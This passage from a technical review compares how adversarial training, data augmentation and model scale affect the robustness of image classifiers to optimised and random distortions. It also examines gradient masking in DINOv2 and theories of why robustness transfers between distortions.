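| Loss of clean accuracy (points) | 12.2 | 7.7 |

Whether adversarial training helps more on the larger network depends on the measure. The ratio of accuracy with adversarial training to accuracy without it is half as large on ConvNeXt-base as on ResNet-50, but this ratio is unreliable when the baseline is close to zero. Another table in the same study gives the ResNet-50 baseline as 1.0, which would raise the ratio from 4.9 to 7.9 with hardly any change in the number of pictures labelled correctly. Per 1,000 attacked pictures, adversarial training adds 63 correct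 labels on ResNet-50 and 126 on ConvNeXt-base. ConvNeXt-base also loses fewer correct labels on unaltered pictures.

These two changes together make adversarial training worthwhile in more situations. With q again standing for the share of pictures that come from an attacker, adversarial training raises overall accuracy when

q · gain in UA2 > (1 − q) · loss of clean accuracy

This requires q above 0.66 for ResNet-50 and above 0.38 for ConvNeXt-base. The threshold is higher if the alternative is a better ordinary network. ConvNeXt-V2 with 89 million parameters has a UA2 of 14.9 and a clean accuracy of 84.9%, and the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base overtakes it only when q is above 0.54.

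The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base is almost certainly the original version, because the study labels its V2 networks as such. If it were a V2 network, the gain would shrink to 7.4 points. One table lists its training limit as 8/255 instead of 4/255. The lower limit is more plausible, because the network's 58.0% accuracy under a 4/255 PGD attack is close to the 56.1% that Singh and colleagues measured with AutoAttack on a ConvNeXt-B they trained at 4/255. Even at 8/255 the pattern would hold, since ResNet-50 gained 8.4 points at that limit and lost 21.6 points of clean accuracy.

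The training recipes are a bigger problem, because Kaufmann and colleagues do not describe how they adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base and ViT-base. Singh and colleagues found that starting from a network trained on clean images raises L∞ robustness, as does training for longer, and heavy augmentation can raise it too. If ConvNeXt-base had these advantages and ResNet-50 did not, some of the difference in the table comes from the recipe. The two networks also differ in design, not just size. The comparison shows that adversarial training still helps a modern network a lot, but it cannot isolate the effect of adding parameters.

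### Which attacks each kind of network withstands

Networks that average near 20 can have very different strengths. The next table breaks down the accuracies, in percent, of three networks without adversarial training and the two with it. Swin-base is a transformer that compares image patches within small windows and is about the size of ConvNeXt-base. ConvNeXt-V2-large is the 198-million-parameter network that also trained on ImageNet-22K. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on 142 million curated, unlabelled images. The table uses its "large" version, which has about 300 million parameters.

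| Attack | Swin-base | ConvNeXt-V2-large | DINOv2-large | ConvNeXt-base, L∞ | ViT-base, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 39.0 | 52.6 |
| Snow | 4.3 | 4.0 | 14.2 | 30.2 | 27.1 |
| Wood | 24.6 | 34.4 | 39.7 | 47.9 | 47.2 |
| Pixel | 6.9 | 15.5 | 17.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 |
| Elastic | 31.4 | 39.1 | 42.6 | 23.8 | 26.3 |
| Glitch | 16.2 | 21.4 | 17.7 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.0 | 16.1 | 46.2 | 2.5 | 8.1 |
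| Gabor | 32.0 | 23.1 | 29.9 | 12.8 | 19.5 |
| Average of all eight | 15.2 | 19.2 | 27.7 | 22.3 | 25.8 |
| Average without JPEG | 17.3 | 21.9 | 29.6 | 20.0 | 22.0 |

The adversarially trained networks lead clearly on JPEG, Snow and Wood. The others lead on Elastic, Glitch and Gabor, and the two larger of these also lead on Kaleidoscope. Higher clean accuracy explains only part of the lead on Elastic, because ConvNeXt-V2-large keeps 45% of its clean accuracy under that attack, while the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base keeps 31%. On ResNet-50, adversarial training was far ahead of CutMix on Glitch, but that advantage disappeared with the newer designs.

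JPEG again has a large effect on the ranking. Without it, ConvNeXt-V2-large is level with the adversarially trained ViT-base and ahead of the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base, and its clean accuracy is more than 10 points higher than either model's. It is also more than twice their size, so this is not a fair comparison of training methods. But someone who can run a larger network and does not expect JPEG-like attacks would gain little from the adversarially trained models.

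Adversarial training looks better against an attacker who chooses the worst distortion. Swin-base and ConvNeXt-V2-large have 0% accuracy under JPEG, whereas the adversarially trained ViT-base has a lowest accuracy of 8.1%, under Kaleidoscope. The best L2-trained ResNet-50 has a lowest accuracy of 0.3%.

Random Kaleidoscope polygons had cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 6.3%. They reduced the accuracy of ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, which is about the same size, only from 82.1% to 60.7%, but an adversarially trained Swin-small fell from 71.1% to 10.2%. L∞ training did not enable Swin-small to recognise objects behind random polygons, and a network that cannot do so will also fail against polygons optimised to fool it.

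The ordinary networks also do better when the attacker does not have their weights. In Kaufmann and colleagues' transfer experiment on 1,000 pictures, ConvNeXt-V2-tiny kept 65% to 68% accuracy under attacks computed on three other networks, while the adversarially trained Swin-small kept about 50%. This gap of 15 points or more is larger than the difference in the two networks' clean accuracy.

### DINOv2 under AutoAttack

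DINOv2 has the highest UA2 in the table, without any adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues tested its L∞ accuracy with the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack, which adjust the step size automatically. APGD-CE keeps the cross-entropy loss, while APGD-T uses a different loss and pushes the model towards particular wrong labels. The table compares DINOv2-large with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (L∞, 8/255), in percent accuracy.

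| L∞ limit of the attack | ResNet-50: PGD | ResNet-50: both APGD attacks | DINOv2: PGD | DINOv2: APGD-CE | DINOv2: both APGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 38.9 | 33.8 | 15.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | 23.9 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The PGD results for DINOv2 already suggested a problem with the attack. Quadrupling the perturbation limit halved the ResNet-50's accuracy but lowered DINOv2's by only 2.3 points. An attack that barely improves with four times the room is probably stuck, which is one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described. Adjusting the step size was enough to make DINOv2 misclassify nearly all of the remaining images, and using the second loss made it misclassify the rest.

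On the 100-class version of ImageNet, the attack's loss function mattered more. DINOv2-large kept 39.7% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and 17.3% under APGD-CE, and adding APGD-T reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

DINOv2's UA2 of 27.7 could still be right, because AutoAttack works only within Lp limits and nobody has rerun the eight core attacks with a better optimiser. But those attacks also use PGD, so the score is an upper bound, possibly a loose one. The JPEG result is the most doubtful component because JPEG is the attack closest to an L∞ change. No other network without adversarial training in the study's main table scores above 0.2% on it. If DINOv2's JPEG accuracy were zero, its UA2 would be 25.9, about the same as the adversarially trained ViT-base's.

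The error could be larger. DINOv2's lowest scores on the eight attacks are 14.2% on Snow and 14.3% on JPEG, almost identical to its 14.4% under PGD at 8/255. This may be because PGD makes no progress on about 14% of the pictures, whichever distortion it adjusts. If a better attack broke all of those pictures, each score would fall by about 14 points and UA2 would be about 13.5. That is a guess at the worst case, because some of them would probably survive Wood or Elastic anyway. Still, a 1.9-point lead over ViT-base is too small to rely on.

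Results for other self-supervised networks depend just as heavily on the attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, kept 60.3% accuracy on ImageNet under an attack called Jitter, 25.7% and 0.2% under two settings of PGD, and 0% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. A network trained on labels had a similar range, from 62.8% under Jitter to 0.02% under Carlini-Wagner. The attacks allow changes of different sizes, so the spread alone is not evidence of masking, but a single accuracy figure for a network without adversarial training means little unless it comes from a strong attack.

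### The missing comparison with augmentation

Kaufmann and colleagues' tables include no large networks trained with AugMix, DeepAugment or PixMix, so they cannot show whether those methods catch up with adversarial training as networks grow.

The ordinary ConvNeXt and Swin networks do not fill this gap. They are trained with heavy augmentation, but they also have new designs, longer training and, for some, self-supervised pre-training. The improvement from ResNet-50's 1.6 to ConvNeXt-base's 9.7 combines the effects of all of these. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base does not necessarily show the effect of adversarial training alone either, because its recipe may also include augmentation.

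Separating the effects of augmentation, adversarial training and model size would take four networks of the same design and size, trained with augmentation, adversarial training, both or neither, and then the same four at another size. Singh and colleagues came close to part of this by varying augmentation during adversarial training on ConvNeXt and ViT networks, but they tested only Lp attacks. The 2023 tables also include no large L2-trained network, although L2 training produced the best Lp-trained ResNet-50. The advice to prefer L2 over L∞ therefore rests on one small network.

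### Size and data against random distortions

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 released networks with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, none of them adversarially trained. They used six groups of distortions: random colour changes, two kinds of geometric overlay, objects pasted onto new backgrounds, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. None of these distortions is optimised against the network, so the results belong with those on random corruptions, although the paper calls the distortions black-box attacks.

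Their measure is the attack success rate, the share of pictures that a network labels correctly at first and wrongly after the distortion. Lower is better, and clean errors do not count. They averaged it over the six groups and fitted a line for the number of parameters and another for the number of training pictures:

success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(parameters)
success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(training pictures)

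Multiplying the parameters by ten therefore lowers the success rate by 13.4 percentage points, and multiplying the data by ten lowers it by 3.2 points. The first formula gives a success rate of 42% for a network the size of ResNet-50 and 29% for one ten times as large.

Large networks usually train on more data, so each line partly reflects the effect of the other variable. In a joint fit, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the success rate by 12.5 points, while a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only 0.5. Comparing models within one family avoids some of this problem. The four sizes of DINOv2 were all trained on the same 142 million images. The table gives their success rates in percent, with ResNet-50 for reference.

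| Network | Parameters (millions) | Colour changes | Circle overlays | Polygon overlays | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 7.4 | 80.4 | 81.9 | 19.7 |
| DINOv2-S | 22.8 | 4.9 | 60.2 | 39.7 | 21.6 |
| DINOv2-B | 86.6 | 3.2 | 41.9 | 21.9 | 16.0 |
| DINOv2-L | 306 | 2.0 | 21.2 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| DINOv2-G | 1,140 | 1.9 | 13.4 | 8.1 | 10.7 |

Size helped most with overlays. The smallest DINOv2 failed on 60% of the pictures with circles drawn over them, and the largest failed on 13%. Colour changes were already easy for the smallest network, and new backgrounds stopped getting easier after DINOv2-L. The table also shows again that robustness to random distortions does not imply robustness to optimised ones. DINOv2-L is among the most robust of the 36 networks in the table, but the same design has zero accuracy under AutoAttack.

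The small effect of data in the joint fit needs careful interpretation. Zimmerli and colleagues compared one design of CLIP, a network that learns from pictures paired with captions, across four datasets. Going from 400 million to 2.5 billion pictures from the same source lowered the success rate from 27.1% to 24.3%, close to what the simple formula for data predicts. A different mixture of 2 billion pictures gave 18.5%. The choice of pictures therefore mattered more than their number, and a formula based on counts cannot capture that effect.

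The joint formula also adds one term for model size and one for data, so it assumes that size helps equally at every amount of data. Earlier results contradict this. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, compared vision transformers (ViTs) with ResNets after pre-training on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. With 1.3 million images, larger ViTs were no more robust on ImageNet-C than smaller ones, and ViTs did worse than ResNets of similar size. With 300 million, error rates fell steadily as networks grew up to about a hundredfold, and fell faster for ViTs than for ResNets.

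Bhojanapalli and colleagues also attacked the networks with PGD on 1,000 images, at an L∞ limit of one brightness step. Larger networks and more pre-training data both raised accuracy, but the gains from size became small beyond 300 million parameters. The attack used eight steps, so given the DINOv2 result, these accuracies are best read as upper bounds.

The spatial attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect its results. It tried 2,511 combinations of rotation and shift on each picture and counted the picture as wrong if the network misclassified it under any of them. ViTs that cut the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels did about as well as ResNets of comparable size, while those with 32 by 32 patches did much worse. Patch size can therefore matter as well as the number of parameters.

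### How much a small network can learn from a few masks

Growing a network is an inefficient way to gain robustness to a distortion that a designer can partly anticipate. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-50s for three epochs on ImageNet, with polygons drawn over half of the training pictures. This is data augmentation rather than adversarial fine-tuning, as they call it, because they did not choose the polygons to exploit the network's weaknesses.

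One of the networks was trained only on triangle masks, four to a row, in one colour scheme and at an opacity of 64 out of 255. It was tested on the ten ImageNette classes with denser masks of hexagons, seven to a row, in the same colours. For comparison, six people labelled 25 pictures at each opacity. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | No mask | Opacity 64 | Opacity 96 | Opacity 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
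| ResNet-50 | 99.9 | 89.3 | 52.1 | 26.2 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on triangles | 99.9 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 87.2 |
| ViT-B | 99.7 | 98.2 | 90.0 | 59.5 |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0 | 99.3 | 95.8 | 86.5 |
| People | 100.0 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 93.3 |

Fine-tuning ResNet-50 for three epochs on triangle distortions made it as robust to hexagon distortions as DINOv2-B, which has more than three times as many parameters and was trained on over a hundred times as many images. Clean accuracy on the full ImageNet test fell from 80.0% for the original network to between 75% and 77% for the fine-tuned ones.

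The gain carried over to other shapes. With masks of five-sided or twenty-sided polygons, the distortion's success rate was below 16% for all the fine-tuned networks, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for the original. The gain also carried over to a mask with twice the opacity and to one rotated by 45 degrees.

The robustness gained from polygon training carried over much less well to new colours. The network trained on one colour scheme failed more often on the other two, and all three networks did worse on a scheme that none had seen. The network trained on randomly chosen shapes and two colour schemes beat the others by 18% on masks that differed from its training masks in every respect. More varied augmentation therefore helped, but DINOv2 is also robust to colour changes and new backgrounds, which none of the polygon training addressed.

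### When every network gets adversarial training

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines model size with adversarial training held fixed. The study fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on each of six small datasets, such as flowers, aircraft and satellite pictures, using L∞ changes of at most 4/255 throughout. It then measured accuracy on clean pictures, under AutoAttack with L∞, L2 and L1 limits, and on 11 random corruptions. Only the L2 and L1 attacks and the corruptions were unseen, so the combined scores below include two tests that do not measure transfer, clean accuracy and accuracy under the L∞ attack.

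The networks fell into three size classes. The study adds up each network's accuracy over the six datasets and five tests, so a perfect network would score 30. Dividing by 30 gives the average accuracy of the best network in each class after 50 epochs of fine-tuning:

| Parameters (millions) | Best network | Total score | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | CoaT (tiny) | 15.83 | 53 |
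| 25–30 | ConvNeXt (tiny) | 16.49 | 55 |
| 80–90 | ConvNeXt (base) | 19.79 | 66 |

Going from the small to the medium class added 2 points, and going from medium to large added 11. The small class includes networks that mix convolution with attention, and these did unusually well for their size. All three winners used the TRADES loss, whose advantage over standard adversarial training increased with model size.

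The benefit of size depended on how the network was trained before fine-tuning. Going from medium to large raised the study's aggregate score by 43% for networks trained on labelled images and by 80% for those trained on unlabelled images. For networks already adversarially trained on ImageNet, the increase was only 12%, mainly because the medium-sized ones already scored well. These percentages are changes in the aggregate score, not in accuracy, so they cannot be compared with the UA2 figures.

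Adversarial pretraining was most useful when fine-tuning was limited. When fine-tuning lasted only 5 epochs or changed only the last layer, the three best results all came from adversarially pretrained networks. With 50 epochs, the best of these networks ranked ninth of 80, and the top result came from a ConvNeXt-base pretrained on labelled ImageNet-22K images.

The study also measured how well a network's rank on one of the five tests predicts its rank on another. The average correlation was 0.61 among small networks, 0.68 among medium ones and 0.85 among large ones. An L∞ score therefore predicts robustness to other distortions better among large networks, at least for Lp attacks and random corruptions. The study did not include optimised snow, polygons or warping. It also used the same standard augmentation for every network, so it does not test whether stronger augmentation would help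 small networks more than large ones.

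## Why robustness carries over to some distortions and not to others

A network can withstand one distortion well and fail almost completely under another. The adversarially trained ViT-base of 2023, for example, kept 52.6% accuracy under the optimised JPEG attack but only 8.1% under Kaleidoscope. Researchers have traced such differences to four things: the frequencies a distortion changes, its similarity to the training images, the flatness of the training loss around the final weights, and the spread of the network's features under attack. Each explanation is useful to a defender only if it can predict which distortions a training method will handle before anyone tests them.

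### High and low frequencies

Any picture is a sum of waves of brightness. In a CIFAR-10 thumbnail, which is 32 pixels wide, the longest wave goes from dark to light and back once across the picture, and the shortest alternates from one pixel to the next. The long waves, or low frequencies, carry broad areas of light and shade, and the short waves, or high frequencies, carry edges and fine texture. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, but networks can use both. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. The networks reached over 30% accuracy with only low frequencies, which made the pictures look like blobs of colour, and over 50% with only high frequencies, which people can hardly see.

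Yin and colleagues proposed that adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both make a network rely more on low frequencies. Such a network should do better on distortions that mainly change high frequencies, such as noise and many kinds of blur, and worse on fog and contrast changes, which mainly alter low ones. Lowering contrast moves every pixel value towards the picture's average. At 40% contrast, each pixel moves 60% of the way, so the change is a scaled copy of the picture, with the same mix of mostly low frequencies.

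Adversarial training probably biases networks towards low frequencies because photographs have little energy at high frequencies. Suppose a picture contains a low-frequency wave of strength 10 and a high-frequency wave of strength 0.2. An attacker who can add a wave of strength 0.5 can reverse the high-frequency wave but barely change the low-frequency one, so the network learns to rely on the low-frequency wave.

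Yin and colleagues tested this idea on three CIFAR-10 networks, one trained ordinarily, one trained adversarially and one trained on Gaussian noise. They added a single wave with an L2 norm of 4 to each of 1,000 test images and repeated this for every frequency. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two made far fewer errors at high frequencies and slightly more at the lowest. With stronger noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

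Placing a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network raised accuracy on noise and blur and lowered it on fog and contrast, the same pattern that adversarial training produces. This is the best evidence for the frequency explanation, because the filter changes only which frequencies the network receives.

The explanation gives a number for each corruption that does not depend on the network under test. For a corruption C and a picture X, it is the share of the change that lies in the high frequencies:

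share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

Across the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training, Gaussian noise augmentation and a low-pass filter raised accuracy most when a large share of the corruption was in the high frequencies, and lowered it when that share was small.

The explanation failed a more direct test. If the problem with fog is its low frequencies, training on low-frequency noise should help. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", which they built to have, on average, the same strength as fog at every frequency. The table gives accuracy on real fog in percent.

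| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves, but it was 28 points less accurate in the thickest fog. Two distortions can have the same spectrum and still look different, because the spectrum shows how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up. Fog also fades the object, whereas noise is added on top of it. A network trained to ignore gradual changes in brightness may have had little left to use once fog had hidden the edges.

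The frequency explanation also doesn't fully account for noise. Adversarial training raised accuracy on noisy pictures for CIFAR-10 but lowered it for ImageNet. Much of the ImageNet drop comes from lost accuracy on clean pictures, but the explanation gives no way to predict when that loss will outweigh the gain. The frequency bias may also vary between networks. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measured it by splitting the gradient of a network with respect to its input into frequencies. The frequencies that mattered most depended on the dataset and architecture as well as the training method. Networks trained with a penalty that changes this sensitivity were more accurate on robustness tests, so frequency seems to have some causal role.

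Yin and colleagues concluded that more varied augmentation would avoid the trade-off, citing AutoAugment, which improved accuracy on nearly all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. But AutoAugment's edits include changes to contrast, brightness and sharpness, so a simpler possible explanation is that the model trained on distortions similar to some of those in the test.

### Similarity to the training pictures

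Recipes such as AugMix leave out the exact corruptions used in the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argued that this does not guarantee that a test distortion is unseen. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on one type of edit at a time, overlaying several random versions of it as AugMix does, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric edits such as shifts helped a great deal, while colour edits did not help at all. Although none of the edits was a blur, overlaying several shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred.

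To measure this kind of similarity, they first gave every distortion t a position in a feature space:

f(t) = the average over pictures x of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

Here h(x) is the last hidden layer of a network that had only ordinary training. The position therefore records how t shifts the features of an average picture. The distance between an augmentation and a corruption is then

MSD = the minimum over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − the average of f(c) over the corruption's random versions‖

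Minimal sample distance (MSD) measures how far a corruption is from the closest augmentation sample, whereas the usual alternative would compare the average augmentation with the average corruption. Suppose the corruption sits at the point (10, 0), and an augmentation produces 99 samples at (0, 0) and one at (9, 0). The two averages are 9.91 apart, but the closest sample is only 1 away. Mintun and colleagues chose the minimum because networks can learn from rare examples. When they trained on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

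They then trained a network on each of the 512 possible subsets of the nine edits used in AugMix. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that both rank the 512 recipes in the same order. The links also make visual sense. Recipes with solarising, which creates bright pixels, were closer to impulse noise and did better on it, and the same was true of recipes with sideways shifts and motion blur. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between photographs that an average represents it poorly. Published recipes followed the same trend. Patch Gaussian, for example, was close to the noise corruptions.

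If augmentations help because they resemble the test corruptions, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built CIFAR-10-C̄ and ImageNet-C̄ by drawing up a larger set of candidate corruptions and picking those far from the existing benchmark in their feature space. Augmentations designed for robustness did markedly worse on the new sets, although some still beat ordinary training.

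No fixed set of corruptions is equally unlike every method's training images. In the PixMix paper, the EDSR half of DeepAugment lowered the corruption score on ImageNet-C by 16% relative to ordinary training, but lowered the error on ImageNet-C̄ by only 10%. PixMix lowered them by 16% and 27%, probably because ImageNet-C̄ contains overlays like those PixMix trains on.

The similarity measure describes a corruption by its average. This is an important limit for the comparison with adversarial training, because an attacker looks for the least typical version of the corruption, which may be far from that average.

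### Flat minima

Yoo and Yoon offered a more general theory, in which a good augmentation makes the network insensitive to small changes in its weights. The loss minimum that training reaches is b-flat if moving the weights θ by any Δ of length up to b leaves the average training loss unchanged. Earlier work links flat minima to better performance on new data.

The theory needs one condition. For some radius γ greater than zero, the augmentation must be able to produce every picture within distance γ of the original:

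p(x + δ | x) > 0 for all ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

The argument then has three steps:

1. A small change to the picture has the same effect on the network's output as some small change to the weights, and the reverse. Yoo and Yoon show this by treating the network as linear near the picture and near the weights.
2. If training drives the loss to zero on every picture within γ, the loss must therefore also be zero for all weights within a distance of γ · σ_x / σ_θ. Here σ_x measures how weakly the output can respond to a change in the picture, and σ_θ how strongly it can respond to a change in the weights. The minimum is flat over at least that radius.
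3. A flatter minimum gives a tighter upper limit on the error under a new distribution T.

The limit in the third step is

error on T < loss on the augmented training pictures + ½ · Div(D, T) + a term that shrinks as γ grows

where Div(D, T) measures how different the test distribution T is from the original distribution D. This is the only term that involves T, and it is the same for every augmentation. If one augmentation has a lower limit than another on fog, it also has a lower limit on snow and under attack. The theory can therefore suggest that an augmentation is good in general, but it cannot explain why robustness carries over to one distortion and not another.

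The guaranteed flat region is also tiny. Yoo and Yoon measured σ_x = 0.20 and σ_θ = 52.56 on CIFAR-100, which with γ = 0.1 gives a radius of 0.0004 for all the network's weights together.

The condition is also stricter than it looks. AugMix builds each picture from a few random numbers, so its copies cannot fill a ball in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR picture, however close to the original some of them are. The experiments measured only the share of copies within a given distance of the original. The table lists this share and the average error on random corruptions, both in percent. RandAugment is described earlier, and StyleAug repaints pictures in random styles.

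| Training | CIFAR-100: copies within 0.5 | CIFAR-100-C error | ImageNet: copies within 40 | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 59.1 | – | 69.4 |
| AugMix | 9.9 | 42.6 | 1.1 | 69.3 |
| RandAugment | 3.8 | 46.6 | 0.3 | 66.9 |
| PixMix | 0.1 | 35.1 | 0.5 | 61.5 |
| DeepAugment | 0.0 | 62.3 | 1.1 | 56.7 |
| StyleAug | 0.0 | 70.9 | 0.0 | 75.5 |

The theory best explains DeepAugment, which leaves the neighbourhood empty on CIFAR-100, where it does harm, and fills it on ImageNet, where it does best. StyleAug fits the theory too. Yoo and Yoon also claim that denser coverage brings larger gains, but their own table is inconsistent with this. PixMix has far fewer close copies than AugMix on CIFAR-100 but a much lower error. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment are equally dense, but DeepAugment gained 12.7 points and AugMix gained nothing. The AugMix result may be due to the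 short training, because other studies found clear gains for AugMix on ImageNet-C.

The ranking of methods also changes with the test, which the error limit cannot account for. On Tiny ImageNet, PixMix had the lowest error on random corruptions, 61.5% compared with 74.6% for ordinary training. But under an L2 attack, its error was higher than that of ordinary training, 63.6% compared with 57.9%.

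Yoo and Yoon report even larger gains on CIFAR-10-C̄ and CIFAR-100-C̄, but these figures are hard to believe. In their results, AugMix has an error of 5.0% on CIFAR-100-C̄ but 29.6% on unaltered test pictures, and distorting pictures should not make them easier to classify. The corrupted set may have contained training pictures.

### Combining coverage near and far

From the same theory, Yoo and Yoon predicted that a method with dense coverage improves one without it, whereas two methods with empty neighbourhoods gain little from each other. They tested this on CIFAR by combining AugMix, DeepAugment and StyleAug in pairs. Their results confirmed the prediction, as adding AugMix to DeepAugment cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 31.9% to 15.0%.

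The results are the reverse of the prediction when each pair is compared with the better of its two methods alone. AugMix alone had an error of 15.2%, so adding DeepAugment barely helped, and on CIFAR-100-C the pair did slightly worse than AugMix alone. DeepAugment and StyleAug were predicted to gain little from being combined, but together they had an error of 24.8% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 30.5% for the better of the two alone, and 53.5% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 62.3%.

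The other prediction is that adding AugMix to adversarial training should cover the large shifts, such as fog, that adversarial training misses. Yoo and Yoon conjecture that adversarial training finds minima that are flat over only a small radius, enough to absorb changes within the training limit but not larger ones. AugMix produces copies both near the original image and far from it. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 in percent.

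| Test | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with AugMix | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random corruptions | 24.1 | 15.4 | 15.2 |
| L2 attack, ε = 0.5 | 69.2 | 62.9 | 70.7 |
| L∞ attack, ε = 8/255 | 94.6 | 98.4 | 99.6 |

The L2 result fits the conjecture, since combining AugMix with adversarial training beat either method alone. But the combination only matched AugMix on random corruptions, and adding AugMix made adversarial training worse under the L∞ attack.

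But the adversarially trained network is a poor test case, because it was trained with a single attack step at 8/255 and kept only about 5% accuracy under a seven-step attack of the same size, far less than the network of Mądry and colleagues. Wong and colleagues had seen single-step training collapse in this way. The gains from adding PixMix to L∞ training on CIFAR-10 are better evidence that the two methods complement each other, although they provide no evidence about flatness.

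### The spread of features under attack

Dai and colleagues took the attacker's side of the problem in their 2022 paper. They call the set of pictures that the attacker may produce during training S(x), and the larger set available at test time T(x). They split the network f into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g, and defined the variation of the features over a set N as the greatest distance between two pictures in it:

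V(h, N) = the average over x of [ the maximum over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

If L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses under the two attacks, their theorem states that

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

The constant σ limits how fast the output of g can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. The proof is short:

1. The left side is the average difference between the highest loss in T(x) and the highest loss in S(x). It cannot exceed the greatest difference in loss between any picture x₁ in T(x) and any picture x₂ in S(x).
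2. That difference is at most ρ times the distance between the network's outputs on x₁ and x₂.
3. The distance between the outputs is at most σ times the distance between the features.
4. Every picture in S(x) is also in T(x), so the distance between the features is at most the variation over T.

The right side contains the spread under the unseen attack, which a defender cannot compute. Dai and colleagues relate it to the spread under the training attack by assuming an expansion function s, with V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor under consideration. Reducing the spread under the training attack then lowers the upper limit on the spread under the unseen one. Such a function does not always exist. If S(x) contains only the clean picture, the training spread is always zero and gives no information about T. For linear feature extractors and Lp attacks, they prove that a linear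 s exists, provided the extractor does not respond far more strongly in some directions than in others. For real networks, they estimated s by measuring both spreads on 315 adversarially trained ResNet-18s and drawing the lowest straight line above all the points.

The bound is loose because the first step of the proof compares the most harmful image in T(x) with the least harmful one in S(x). The bound on the extra loss therefore stays above zero even when T and S are the same. For example, a CIFAR-10 network trained with an L∞ limit of 8/255 had a loss of 0.93 under its training attack and a variation of 4.90. For an added L2 attack with a limit of 0.5, the fitted line has a slope of 1. With ρ = √2 and σ = 1, the predicted loss is 0.93 + √2 × 4.90 ≈ 7.86. The actual loss was 0.93, because the L2 attack did no extra harm.

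The table compares predicted and actual losses for four such networks. The penalty is the regulariser described below. For the L∞-trained networks, the unseen attacks are L∞ with a limit of 16/255, L2 with a limit of 0.5, and a warping attack called StAdv. For the L2-trained networks, the unseen attacks are L∞ with a limit of 8/255, L2 with a limit of 1, and StAdv.

| Training | L∞ attack: predicted, actual | L2 attack: predicted, actual | Warping: predicted, actual |
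|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 12.85, 2.44 | 7.86, 0.93 | 9.87, 5.13 |
| L∞ with penalty | 3.64, 1.76 | 2.64, 1.27 | 3.05, 2.11 |
| L2 | 18.52, 2.65 | 1.91, 1.93 | 16.51, 12.26 |
| L2 with penalty | 5.38, 1.77 | 1.16, 1.51 | 4.88, 2.10 |

A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3, so a predicted upper limit of 12.85 is of very little use. The predicted order of the attacks is also wrong, with L∞ as the most harmful in all four rows, although warping did the most damage in each. Two of the L2 predictions are below the actual loss, which is impossible for a valid upper limit, so the measured spreads were probably too small.

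Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their limits can be loose. They also prove a tighter version, which replaces the variation with

the average over x of [ the maximum over x₁ in T(x) of the minimum over x₂ in S(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

This measure is the distance between the training attack and the unseen picture farthest from it, and it is zero when T and S are the same. It closely resembles minimal sample distance, but it uses the worst case of the unseen distortion, while Mintun and colleagues use the average.

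### Variation regularisation and perceptual training

The theory did lead to a useful training method. Variation regularisation adds the spread under the training attack to the usual loss:

the maximum over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) + λ · the maximum over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

PGD searches for the second maximum by starting from two random points near the picture and moving both at once to push their features apart. The penalty does not use the label. Unlike the penalty in TRADES, which compares the clean picture with an attacked one, it compares any two pictures within the limit.

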